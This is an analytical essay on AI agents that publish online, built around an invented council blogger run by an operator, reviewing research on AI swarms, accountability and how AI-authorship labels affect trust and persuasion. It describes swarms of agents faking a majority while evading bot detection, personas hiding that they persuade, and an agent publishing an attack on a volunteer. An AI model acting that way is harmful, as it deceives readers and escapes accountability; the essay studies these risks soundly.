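*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that swarms of malicious AI agents could create a "synthetic consensus", in which people change their opinions to match a majority that doesn't exist. The agents in a swarm keep lasting identities and memories, and work towards a shared goal while varying what they say and how they say it. They adapt to the responses they get, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older botnets could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same time, which a swarm can avoid.

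Suppose 50 accounts comment on Reeve's plan for twelve flats. Thirty belong to residents, 10 of whom support the plan and 20 of whom oppose it. The other 20 are agents run by one operator. Each agent has its own name, writing style and history of posts about buses and bin collections, and all 20 support the plan. A reader who counts the comments finds 30 in favour and 20 against, although the residents who commented oppose the flats by two to one.

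The error can be even larger on a question of fact. Suppose all 20 agents report that the site never floods. A reader starts out undecided and thinks any one resident would be right about this 60% of the time. A single report should raise her confidence from 50% to 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Each further independent report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so 20 of them would give about 3,300 to 1. If one operator is behind all 20, she has heard from only one source and should have stopped at 60%. Few people calculate this explicitly, but anyone who grows more confident with each new report from these agents is making the same mistake.

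AI labels on the 20 accounts would help her, because she could leave them out of the count. But she might then exclude 20 real people who support the flats, since each could have asked an assistant to post their opinion. She also needs to know how many operators are behind the accounts. That would expose one person who typed all 20 comments by hand, which an AI label would not.

Likes and shares by AI agents cause a similar problem. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* warns that people could mistake them for genuine human opinion, and argues for labelling agents' actions as well as their text. It adds that even complete labelling could fail if people ignored the labels, or if most online content came from AI and the labels were no longer very informative.

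How much harm swarms will do is uncertain. Schroeder and colleagues present their account as conditional, and they cite a 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter that had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and colleagues think AI will remove the limits that human labour placed on such campaigns. That is plausible, but it is a forecast, and the AI-written comments in the Iranian campaign drew little attention.

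People who run swarms are also unlikely to label them, so Schroeder and colleagues put more weight on detecting coordinated accounts, on stronger proof of where content comes from, and on cutting the profits of people who sell manipulation. They also suggest verified but anonymous posting, in which a platform could check who owns an account without telling readers. If the platform also showed which accounts shared an owner, the Aldermere reader could count the owners correctly without learning their names.

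### Accountability

A person harmed by a post may not care much what kind of thing wrote it.

1. Someone whom a post harms should have a way to get it corrected or removed, and to seek compensation if the harm is serious.
2. An AI agent cannot be relied on to correct itself, and it cannot pay compensation.
3. Its operator can do both, or at least can stop the agent.
4. So the person harmed needs a way to reach the operator.

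The conclusion calls for operator disclosure. AI disclosure helps only a little, because the injured person learns just that there must be an operator to look for and that arguing with the author may be pointless. The matplotlib volunteer already knew this about MJ Rathbun, and it didn't get him an answer from a human.

Many AI ethicists hold that humans must answer for what machines do. Sparrow and Flenady quote the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who holds that damage done with a tool is ordinarily the operator's fault, though the manufacturer may be to blame for a defect. Critics reply that it is unfair to blame operators for systems they can neither predict nor control. Löhr retells an example from Andreas Matthias, who imagined a lift that learns from traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed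 its own settings since leaving the factory.

That objection matters for blame, and often for compensation, but many complaints can be resolved without either. If Joan misquotes a councillor, the councillor mainly wants the quotation fixed. Reeve can do that in a minute, even if nobody could have predicted the error.

It is harder to explain why the argument should apply only to AI. Human bloggers also defame people under pen names, and few would conclude that every blogger must publish their real name. One difference is that a complaint to a pseudonymous human usually reaches the person who wrote the post, whereas the councillor's complaint reaches Joan, and Reeve may never see it. Requiring Reeve to read complaints sent to a contact address, or to give his name to the web host, would fix this without publishing his name. Either requirement would leave room for operators who have good reasons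 to stay anonymous.

The Commission's guidelines define a deployer's authority over an AI system as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. But the duties they describe are about telling people that an AI is involved, and none requires deployers to tell a misquoted councillor how to contact them.

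## Do readers trust a text less once they know an AI wrote it?

Most experiments find that readers trust a text or its author less once they learn that an AI was involved. This could mean that readers use the information well, since an AI can't be held accountable for what it writes and makes characteristic mistakes. It could also be a prejudice that drives readers away from honest operators. Researchers can only tell these apart by varying the accuracy of a text as well as its label, and few have done so.

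### Admitting to AI use

The best-known evidence is a set of 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with several thousand participants. In every experiment, people trusted someone less when that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor dropped 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Participants who knew AI well and used it frequently reacted the same way.

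Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output. So an operator who reads every post before publishing it, and says so, can still expect to lose some trust.

Trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector. Martin Reeve would lose some of Aldermere's trust by disclosing the AI use in Joan Pell's biography, and probably more if a resident worked it out and told the town. If he thinks a resident is unlikely to do so, he has a reason not to disclose it.

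Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure reduces trust because it lowers perceived legitimacy, the sense that someone is behaving properly for the setting. People assume that a human does this kind of work, and they learn otherwise from the disclosure. Their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, splits legitimacy into three judgments: whether the conduct is typical, whether the person is committed to the job, and whether they are authentic. The researchers asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a notice dismissing a co-worker. Some participants saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with disclosure and 2.81 without, a gap of just under half a standard deviation.

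Participants who saw the disclosure also rated the director as less typical, less committed and less authentic. The data fit a sequence in which people first notice something unusual and then doubt the director's commitment and sincerity. But the experiment measured those opinions without manipulating them, so the sequence remains a hypothesis. People are also more likely to expect a human to take trouble over a dismissal notice than over a summary of council minutes.

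People disagreed a good deal, which the average doesn't show. In the interview half of the same project, 130 people considered an acquaintance who had told them she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 54 of them had no concerns about whether this was appropriate.

All of this concerns a person who used AI. Joan's readers would learn that Joan doesn't exist, which is a bigger surprise than learning that a colleague used AI to save effort. Their opinion of Reeve might well follow the Arizona pattern, since he would seem unwilling to make the effort to write his own blog.

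### How much of the text the AI wrote

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa et al., 2026) tested whether the penalty grows with the AI's share of the work. Each of 261 readers in Japan read four texts from a set of 18, which included an apology letter, a report of a natural disaster and a blog post about a book. After rating the author of a text, readers were told that a certain percentage of it, from 0 to 100, "was generated or edited by AI". They then saw the supposed AI sentences highlighted and rated the author again. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, with light human correction.

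The higher the percentage, the further the author's ratings fell for trustworthiness, goodwill, competence and likability. Readers also became less interested in future contact with the author. Ratings for trustworthiness, goodwill and likability fell most in personal writing, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital. On that evidence, Joan might lose more trust through replies to residents than through posts.

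The readers' comments help explain the ratings. Of 929 substantive comments, 144 doubted the author's credibility or expertise, and 103 complained about a lack of effort. Another 183 found the use of AI acceptable, mostly when the stated AI share was below half. Readers with better AI skills were more tolerant. This is consistent with Ober's account if familiarity reduces the penalty without removing it.

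Asking people the same questions immediately before and after a revelation encourages them to change their answers, so the size of these falls is doubtful. Responses to the texts described as 0% AI-written show how strongly readers respond to the source. One reader, told that a human had written an entire report, rated its author highly as "very intelligent, capable, and sincere".

### Trust in the author, trust in the text and willingness to share

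The Arizona and Japanese experiments measured trust in a person, but readers can think less of an author and still believe the text. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which readers thought that creators labelled as AI users were less qualified and had made less effort, but readers' trust in the quality of the text didn't change.

Other experiments do find that an AI label affects how readers judge a text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels in most of this research. Half saw an article with an AI label and half saw it without one. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. Some earlier experiments had found lower perceived accuracy or quality, while others had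 found no significant change. The paper suggests that the volunteer panels may be part of the reason for these mixed results.

People can believe a post without wanting to share it. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts illustrated with images. AI labels reduced both belief in the posts and willingness to share them.

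If disclosure mainly hurts readers' opinion of the author, people in Aldermere might still believe Joan's account of the planning committee but lose their affection for her. It would do more damage if they believed the blog less, since it mostly gets its facts right.

### Readers who know and readers who guess

Akpinar and colleagues' own experiment seems to contradict the rest. They showed summaries of research papers to 69 people with a background in machine learning or related subjects. Some were the original human abstracts, some were AI-edited abstracts, and some were written entirely by AI. One group knew which was which, and the other had to guess. The table gives average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

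| Abstract | Readers who guessed | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure may matter more for trust than whether an AI wrote the text, even for fully AI-written abstracts. But trust in those abstracts barely changed with disclosure. Trust in the other two kinds rose, so the AI-written abstracts went from the most trusted to the least. Disclosure therefore seems to have lowered trust in AI-written abstracts relative to human work, although with 69 readers these differences could be due to chance.

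The guessing group also differs from ordinary blog readers, because the survey told them to look for signs of AI. They identified only 3 of 33 AI-written abstracts and suspected some AI involvement in all three kinds of abstract. Disclosure may have raised trust just because readers no longer had to guess. A casual reader of *The Public Gallery* isn't looking for signs of AI, so a label there could introduce a doubt she didn't have.

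An older experiment by Jakesch and colleagues helps explain when that doubt arises. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that participants saw identical human-written Airbnb profiles, presented as the work of either a person or an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles, a pattern Jakesch and colleagues named the Replicant Effect. A label should therefore reduce trust in an agent only slightly on Moltbook, where every account is supposed to be an agent. It should reduce trust more for Joan, who writes among human columnists and commenters.

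### Suspicion without labels

Operators who don't disclose that their agent is an AI may still face suspicion, and so may human authors. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. An AI model scored each review for suspicion that an AI had written the book, and 38 reviews (4.4%) met the threshold. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI and under 6% in every other category.

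Some reviewers had good evidence that a book was AI-generated, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or pictures of the wrong plants, but others had none. Two reviewers accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and one of them wrote that the book "read like copied from ChatGPT". Such readers seem to use "AI-generated" to mean generic or shallow.

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when pictures had no labels, people tended to credit the ones they liked to humans, whoever or whatever had made them. It isn't clear whether liking a picture makes people think a human made it, or thinking a human made it makes them like it. If liking comes first, readers are less likely to suspect an undeclared AI persona that writes well than a human blogger who is dull.

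Dibia found no sign that suspicion hurt sales. Books with at least one accusation had a median bestseller rank of 5.5, against 7 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the comparison can't rule out a serious effect on sales, because the sample included only bestsellers and would have missed any book whose sales suspicion had ruined.

### Do labels make unlabelled items more believable?

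When some items carry an AI label, readers may infer that the rest are human-made, an effect called implied authenticity. The idea comes from fact-checking research by Pennycook and colleagues, who found in 2020 that warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings more believable.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), tested this question with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw twelve mock Instagram posts, six with genuine news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each picture had really happened.

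On a scale from 0 to 1, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.091, or 0.27 standard deviations. A "Misleading" label had almost exactly the same effect. Among people who had seen a label, belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth of the size of that drop. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

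Whether this does harm depends on which unlabelled items people believe more. In the German experiment, belief rose by 0.024 for genuine photographs, which is an improvement, and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The study was also too small to show that the two increases differ.

With half of the AI images labelled, as in the experiment, labels reduce belief in the labelled images far more than they increase belief in the unlabelled ones. If the 0.011 increase is real and stays the same however many AI images carry labels, the two effects would cancel out when about 11% are labelled, since 0.11 × 0.091 is roughly equal to 0.89 × 0.011. Below that level, labels would make people slightly more likely to believe AI images overall. A platform that labelled only the agents whose operators volunteered the information could plausibly fall below it,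 and undeclared agents such as Joan would benefit.

Both experiments used posts with images, so the figures may not carry over to blogs. Explaining the labelling policy may not help much. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that the fact-checking version of the effect persists after participants hear how the labelling works. Labelling verified items worked in Pennycook's research, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label in the same way.

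### Is the penalty a bias?

Suppose 95% of the factual claims on Joan's blog are true, but readers assume 99%, as they might for a careful columnist. An AI label that lowers their estimate to 95% makes it more accurate, even though it reduces trust in true posts as well as false ones. If the label lowered their estimate to 60%, they would be further off than before. Readers who trust the same text less when it carries an AI label therefore aren't necessarily biased. They don't know the text is the same, and the kind of author is reasonable evidence about how often to expect mistakes.

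A label would be more useful still if it reduced trust in false claims more than in true ones. Lin and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. In spring 2024, they showed 433 people in China eight short posts about food safety and disease, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight. Four were accurate, and four were based on rumours that a Chinese fact-checking site had debunked. A random selection carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

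Lin and Zhang expected the label to hurt false posts and help true ones, but it did the reverse. The table shows their statistical model's estimate of how far each kind of post stood above or below a true post with a label.

| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 |

Without labels, participants rated true posts about 0.8 points higher than false ones. With labels, the gap disappeared because ratings fell by 0.21 points for true posts and rose by about 0.71 for false ones.

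Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts a careful explanation. They proposed this after the result contradicted their prediction. They also suggest that favourable attitudes towards AI in China may explain why Western experiments found something different. Participants with more negative attitudes towards AI gave false posts a smaller boost on one of the two topics, but they also marked true posts down more.

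One experiment with eight posts is too little evidence to assume that AI labels generally help false claims, and Lin and Zhang know of no earlier report of the same pattern. But other research also gives little reason to think that labels help readers tell true text from false. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels lowered belief in posts whose claims were true. According to a summary by Pawelczyk and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi found in a 2024 study that an AI label made even accurate headlines less credible, partly because readers assumed that AI had done all the work.

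That assumption would be correct for Joan's blog, so some of the penalty would be fair there, even though it is unfair to a journalist who used AI for one paragraph. Labels have also worked better on images than on text. Pawelczyk and colleagues labeled only pictures that AI had generated or altered, including one that falsely showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. It was right to doubt that this happened. Readers learn much less from a label on a blog post, because an AI can write an accurate report of a vote.

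Readers therefore seem to trust text less in general when it is labeled as AI-written, rather than adjusting their trust to its accuracy. These experiments did not measure how often AI-written posts are wrong, so they cannot show whether readers lower their trust too much. Readers might also respond to a label by checking more, which a credibility rating would not capture.

### One text and a persona followed for months

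Most of the AI text in these experiments came from models that are now old. Lin and Zhang used GPT-4, and Nakano and colleagues used GPT-4o. *LLM or Human?* used abstracts from Llama 3.1 8B, which was small even when it was new. The choice of model matters most for the abstracts, because readers compared them with human work, and a current model would probably do better. In experiments where everyone read the same text under different labels, the model's age matters less than what readers thought of AI at the time.

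Schilke and Reimann expect the trust penalty to shrink as AI use becomes routine, because disclosure would no longer seem like a departure from normal practice. They also expect it to grow where the stakes are higher or where people encounter the AI use repeatedly. Both effects could apply to a council blog that publishes every morning.

Schilke and Reimann also limit their findings to first encounters with strangers, whereas Joan's regular readers have read months of her posts. Readers who have checked the blog against the minutes several times have direct evidence of its accuracy, so learning that Joan is an AI should change their view of its facts less than it would a newcomer's. But a resident who has spent the winter arguing with Joan in the comments may feel deceived. The heavy penalties for personal writing and for being found out both suggest that he would react badly. Labeling Joan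 as an AI from the first post would avoid that problem but would lose some readers at the start.

The experiments with social media posts provide little evidence about which reaction would prevail, because they removed most of what makes a persona. Lin and Zhang left out usernames and profile pictures, and Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred them. The German participants typically finished in about ten minutes, too little time to become attached to anyone.

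## Does disclosure change what readers believe, check and correct?

A reader can lose trust in an author and still adopt the author's opinion, so ratings of trust or sincerity don't show whether a text changed the reader's mind. Persuasion researchers therefore ask people for their view on an issue before and after they read a text or talk to a chatbot.

People's judgements of AI outreach in a survey can differ from how an AI label affects them in a real conversation. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to judge an imagined approach from a campaign. Respondents rated contact from an AI chatbot as less acceptable than contact from a human campaigner, and as worse for their trust in the organisation behind it. But when the same researchers later had people talk to a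 real campaigning chatbot, an AI label had no measurable effect on its influence.

### Labels and persuasion

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on written text. In 2024, the researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told one group that an "expert AI model" had generated the argument, told another that a human policy expert had written it, and didn't tell a third who the author was.

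Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label changed that increase by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). It also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Most people believed the labels. In the AI-label group, 94.6% thought an AI was the author, and in the human-label group, 89.3% thought a human was.

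Gallegos and colleagues treat unlabelled text as the right baseline for judging a labelling law, because human writing would normally carry no label. That baseline makes sense for anonymous text. In their unlabelled group, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. But readers of Joan Pell, the invented council blogger, have her portrait and biography, which amount to a human label, so disclosure would replace a human label with an AI one.

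For that comparison, the estimated loss of persuasion was 1.04 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.89 to a gain of 0.80. Among people who believed the label they saw, the loss was 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. So the experiment can't rule out that a hidden persona would lose about three points of persuasion out of ten if it were disclosed. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that the word "expert" in the AI label may also have made the loss smaller.

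*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar test with live conversation and a much newer model. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Only the on-screen notice varied, and the bot behaved the same way for everyone.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, in points out of 100 |
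|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 |
| The AI label plus the bot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

People learned almost nothing new from the label alone, since 98–99% of every group, including the one with no disclosure, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. The result is therefore of little use for judging disclosure by an agent that passes as a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr don't extend it to social media feeds, where readers may not know who or what wrote a post.

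The fuller notice halved the bot's influence. It quoted the position the bot would argue for, the bot's method and the instruction to hide that it was trying to persuade people. People who saw this notice also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign.

A comparable notice on Joan's blog would state that Martin Reeve runs it, that he has applied to build twelve flats, and that he asked for a writer who is dismissive of people who block new housing. This is more than operator disclosure, because Reeve's name alone wouldn't reveal his instructions. It is also unclear which part of the experiment's notice caused the effect. Readers may have reacted to the order to conceal something, which looks bad whatever the aim, and Reeve gave no such order.

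Other attempts to warn people about an AI's purpose have had weaker effects:

- *Shopping.* In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers learned that an assistant would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label. The assistant's success rate fell from about 61% to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop.
- *Flattery.* *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tended to agree with its users, with 2,610 participants. A plain AI disclosure didn't change how they saw it. Explicit warnings about the flattery made it seem less objective but had limited effect on whether people followed its advice.
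- *Political bias.* In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages implied that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's own party. They weakened its persuasion but did not eliminate it.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI could argue people out of conspiracy theories even after announcing that it would try to change their minds. This may not contradict the British result, because only 132 people received the announcement. Costello and colleagues had calculated that they needed about 150 for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the AI's effect, so they could have missed a reduction of the size that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found.

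The AI's success fell substantially only when it was told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. This may explain why AI labels have so little effect in these experiments, nearly all of which used factual arguments. A reader who finds an argument convincing has little reason to reject it on learning that an AI wrote it. Disclosure would probably do more to weaken an agent that persuades with invented personal experiences, as the University of Zurich's accounts did on Reddit, because the label would discredit the experiences it offers as evidence.

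### Do readers check a labelled author more closely?

Disclosure could still help if it made readers more alert to mistakes. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. It gave 505 Americans 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw only one kind of authorship label and rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5.

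| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| No label | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |

Sound comments received similar ratings under every label. So compared with no label, the human label made people considerably worse at noticing bad reasoning, and the AI label didn't make them better. People who saw either label that put a human first also spent about three minutes less on the task, or six seconds less per comment.

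If this carries over to blogs, Joan's portrait and biography make readers less critical, and deleting them might increase scrutiny as much as adding an AI label would. But the participants had just read an introduction to fallacies and knew they were supposed to judge logic, and few people read a council blog that way. They could also spot a fallacy without outside information, whereas a blog reader has to open the minutes to catch a misquoted councillor.

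None of these experiments recorded whether people opened a source. The nearest evidence is from *Labeling AI-generated media online*, in which people who saw a labelled AI image were slightly less likely to say they would look for more information about the post, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Perhaps they had already decided the image was fake and saw no need to check further.

There is a little more evidence on whether people challenge an AI. In the British chatbot experiment, people who saw the bot's instructions wrote an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 for those who saw no disclosure. They also reported mentally arguing back more than people who saw only the AI label.

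Readers publicly challenge a declared AI on Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's work. In February 2026 X began letting its Grok model draft some notes and revise them in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) classified more than 10,000 of these suggestions in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. About 40% challenged a claim, 7% criticised the sources, and 5% objected to any use of AI.

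Some of this checking worked. Grok adopted 38% of the criticisms of sources, and the notes' ratings improved more when a revision addressed a challenge to the main claim. But most of the volunteers were experienced contributors who had come to the site to find faults. De and colleagues also had no human-drafted notes from the same process for comparison, so nobody knows whether the volunteers would have challenged a human author less.

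### Can a declared AI correct people's beliefs?

An AI agent may also correct other people's mistakes, as when Joan replies to a resident who is wrong about the council's budget. A duty to disclose would do harm if it led people to ignore these corrections.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are persuaded less when they are told they are talking to an AI. Each of the 955 participants held a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, and discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued against it. Some were told they were talking to an AI, and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

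The word "expert" leaves open whether the speaker is human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of that group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues got the same result when they accounted for these suspicions.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), participants debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot that the researchers introduced either as an AI or as a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points under the AI label and by about 13 under the human one, while it rose slightly in a control group. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers had expected the AI label to reduce belief more, because people might feel less judged by a machine.

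Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about who is speaking when the subject is their health, and that the public has grown warier of chatbots. Their human characters were also more specific than Boissin's "expert", which would make any effect of the label easier to detect. The result may also be partly due to exclusions. The analysis left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and people who doubt what they hear about a speaker may also be harder to persuade. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but they may still have differed in how easily they were persuaded.

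Research on written corrections also suggests, on balance, that disclosing AI authorship makes them less effective. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper by Goel and colleagues in which AI-written corrections worked better under a human expert's name. But Ballot and colleagues cite earlier research in which partisan Republicans rated fact-checks as less biased when the stated source was an AI.

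Across persuasion research more broadly, the average difference between AI and human communicators is small. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with about 54,000 participants. The two had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on people's stated intentions. That is a good reason not to rely on stated intentions when judging disclosure.

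Disclosure might therefore leave an AI just as effective at correcting ordinary mistakes, but reduce its effect by perhaps half when the subject is health. Even so, 12% of the people who debated the declared AI in Ballot's experiment went from believing the theory to doubting it, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group.

### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI writers that propose notes. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that one of the first AI writers published 1,143 notes in under three months under the name Zesty Walnut Grackle, a pseudonym X assigned at random. These AI agents publish under invented names, but purple text on the rating form and on each note's own page identifies their notes as AI-generated.

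A Community Note appears publicly under a post only if volunteers who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their AI writer produced 52% of the notes that passed this test in June 2026. On 42% of the posts with a helpful note, every helpful note came from an AI.

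Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, especially the right. Raters were more likely to say that the AI notes had good sources. In ratings that weren't fully favourable, they called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often, but more often said that an AI note wasn't needed, in many cases because the AI had treated a joke as a serious claim and corrected it.

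The share of notes that volunteers approve is harder to interpret:

| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker: one AI writer, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues: notes across the platform | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Li and Bakker's AI usually submitted its notes later than the humans did, so fewer people rated them, and the scoring system penalises notes with few ratings. Among volunteers who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. The platform-wide figures favour AI writers for another reason. Miller and colleagues explain that an AI writer with a good record may submit up to 500 notes a day, while one with a mediocre record may submit 50. This gives operators good reason to hold back doubtful notes, and human volunteers don't face the same pressure.

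Volunteers approve many AI notes despite their visible AI labels. But nobody assigned the labels at random, so the notes might have been rated even higher without them.

A helpful rating also doesn't show that a note changed anyone's mind. Miller and colleagues cite research where reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and other research where a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Measuring both effects separately for AI-written and human-written notes would show whether a declared AI corrects the public as effectively as a person does.

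### Retractions

A retraction comes after readers have absorbed the false claim, and many continue to rely on it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes a typical experiment, in which people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and then that the liquids did not cause it. Asked later what could have caused the explosions, many still mention the liquids. A correction usually reduces reliance on the false claim, but often not to the level found in people who never read it.

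Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, gave 435 people a fictional news report and varied the credibility of both the source of the original claim and the source of the retraction. The same design would suit a study of AI authorship, which could vary whether each source was a human or an AI. There appears to be no published experiment that does so.

The debunking experiments only hint at how well a declared AI's retractions would work. If people find a declared AI less neutral, as Ballot's participants did, its retractions may work less well than a human editor's. But those participants already held their beliefs, and the chatbot wasn't retracting something it had told them. The effect of a retraction is even harder to predict when the original author is a declared AI. Readers might believe its claims less firmly and give them up more easily, but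 Gallegos's results suggest they would absorb an AI's claims about as fully as anyone else's.

Real cases haven't settled the question. MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on a matplotlib volunteer, apologised but left the attack online, and nobody measured what people believed after reading both. When Ars Technica withdrew its article about the incident because of fabricated quotations, some people concluded that the whole story was false. A retraction can therefore lead readers to reject true claims, as well as leave them believing false ones.

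### The missing field experiment

Only one of these questions, whether a declared AI can write corrections that people accept, has been field-tested on accounts that AI agents run. That test, on Community Notes, did not assign AI labels at random. The Zurich experiment measured persuasion on Reddit but had no declared AI accounts for comparison. Nobody seems to have tested whether disclosure on an agent-run blog or social media account changes how far readers are persuaded, how much they check, or how well a retraction works.

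An email newsletter would be a better setting than a public blog, where one reader who saw the label could tell everyone else in the comments. Agents could write council newsletters for several towns, and researchers could randomly assign each subscriber to one of four versions with the same articles:

1. a human persona like Joan's;
2. the newsletter's title, with no persona or label;
3. an AI label;
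4. an AI label with the operator's name, interests and instructions.

The version without a persona matters because Nahar's results suggest that a false human identity may do more harm than a missing label.

Some issues would contain a small, harmless mistake, such as the wrong date for a past meeting. Either the agent or a named human editor, again chosen at random, would later correct it. Subscribers would have to agree beforehand to a study that might withhold information about authorship and include minor errors. The Zurich team never asked its Reddit users for such consent. Asking would lead some subscribers to start looking for an AI, but leaving a month or two between the consent form and the first issue might reduce this.

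| Question | Outcome to measure |
|---|---|
| Are readers persuaded? | Opinions on a local issue before and after several issues of the newsletter |
| Do they check? | The share who open the linked minutes |
| Do they catch errors? | Reports of real mistakes, and mistaken complaints about correct statements |
| Does a retraction work? | Belief in the false statement a week later, compared with people who never received it and people who haven't yet received the correction |
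| Does a retraction go too far? | Belief in true statements from the same article |
| Do they keep reading? | Opened emails and cancelled subscriptions |

Researchers would need to count the real mistakes readers report separately from their mistaken complaints. If a label doubled both, it would have made readers more suspicious but no better at telling true from false.

The experiment would also have to be large, because few subscribers open a source. If 2% did so without a label and 3% did with one, researchers would need about 3,800 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing four versions would take about 15,000 subscribers, far more than a council newsletter could attract in a town the size of Aldermere.

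## What does European Union law require of an agent that publishes?

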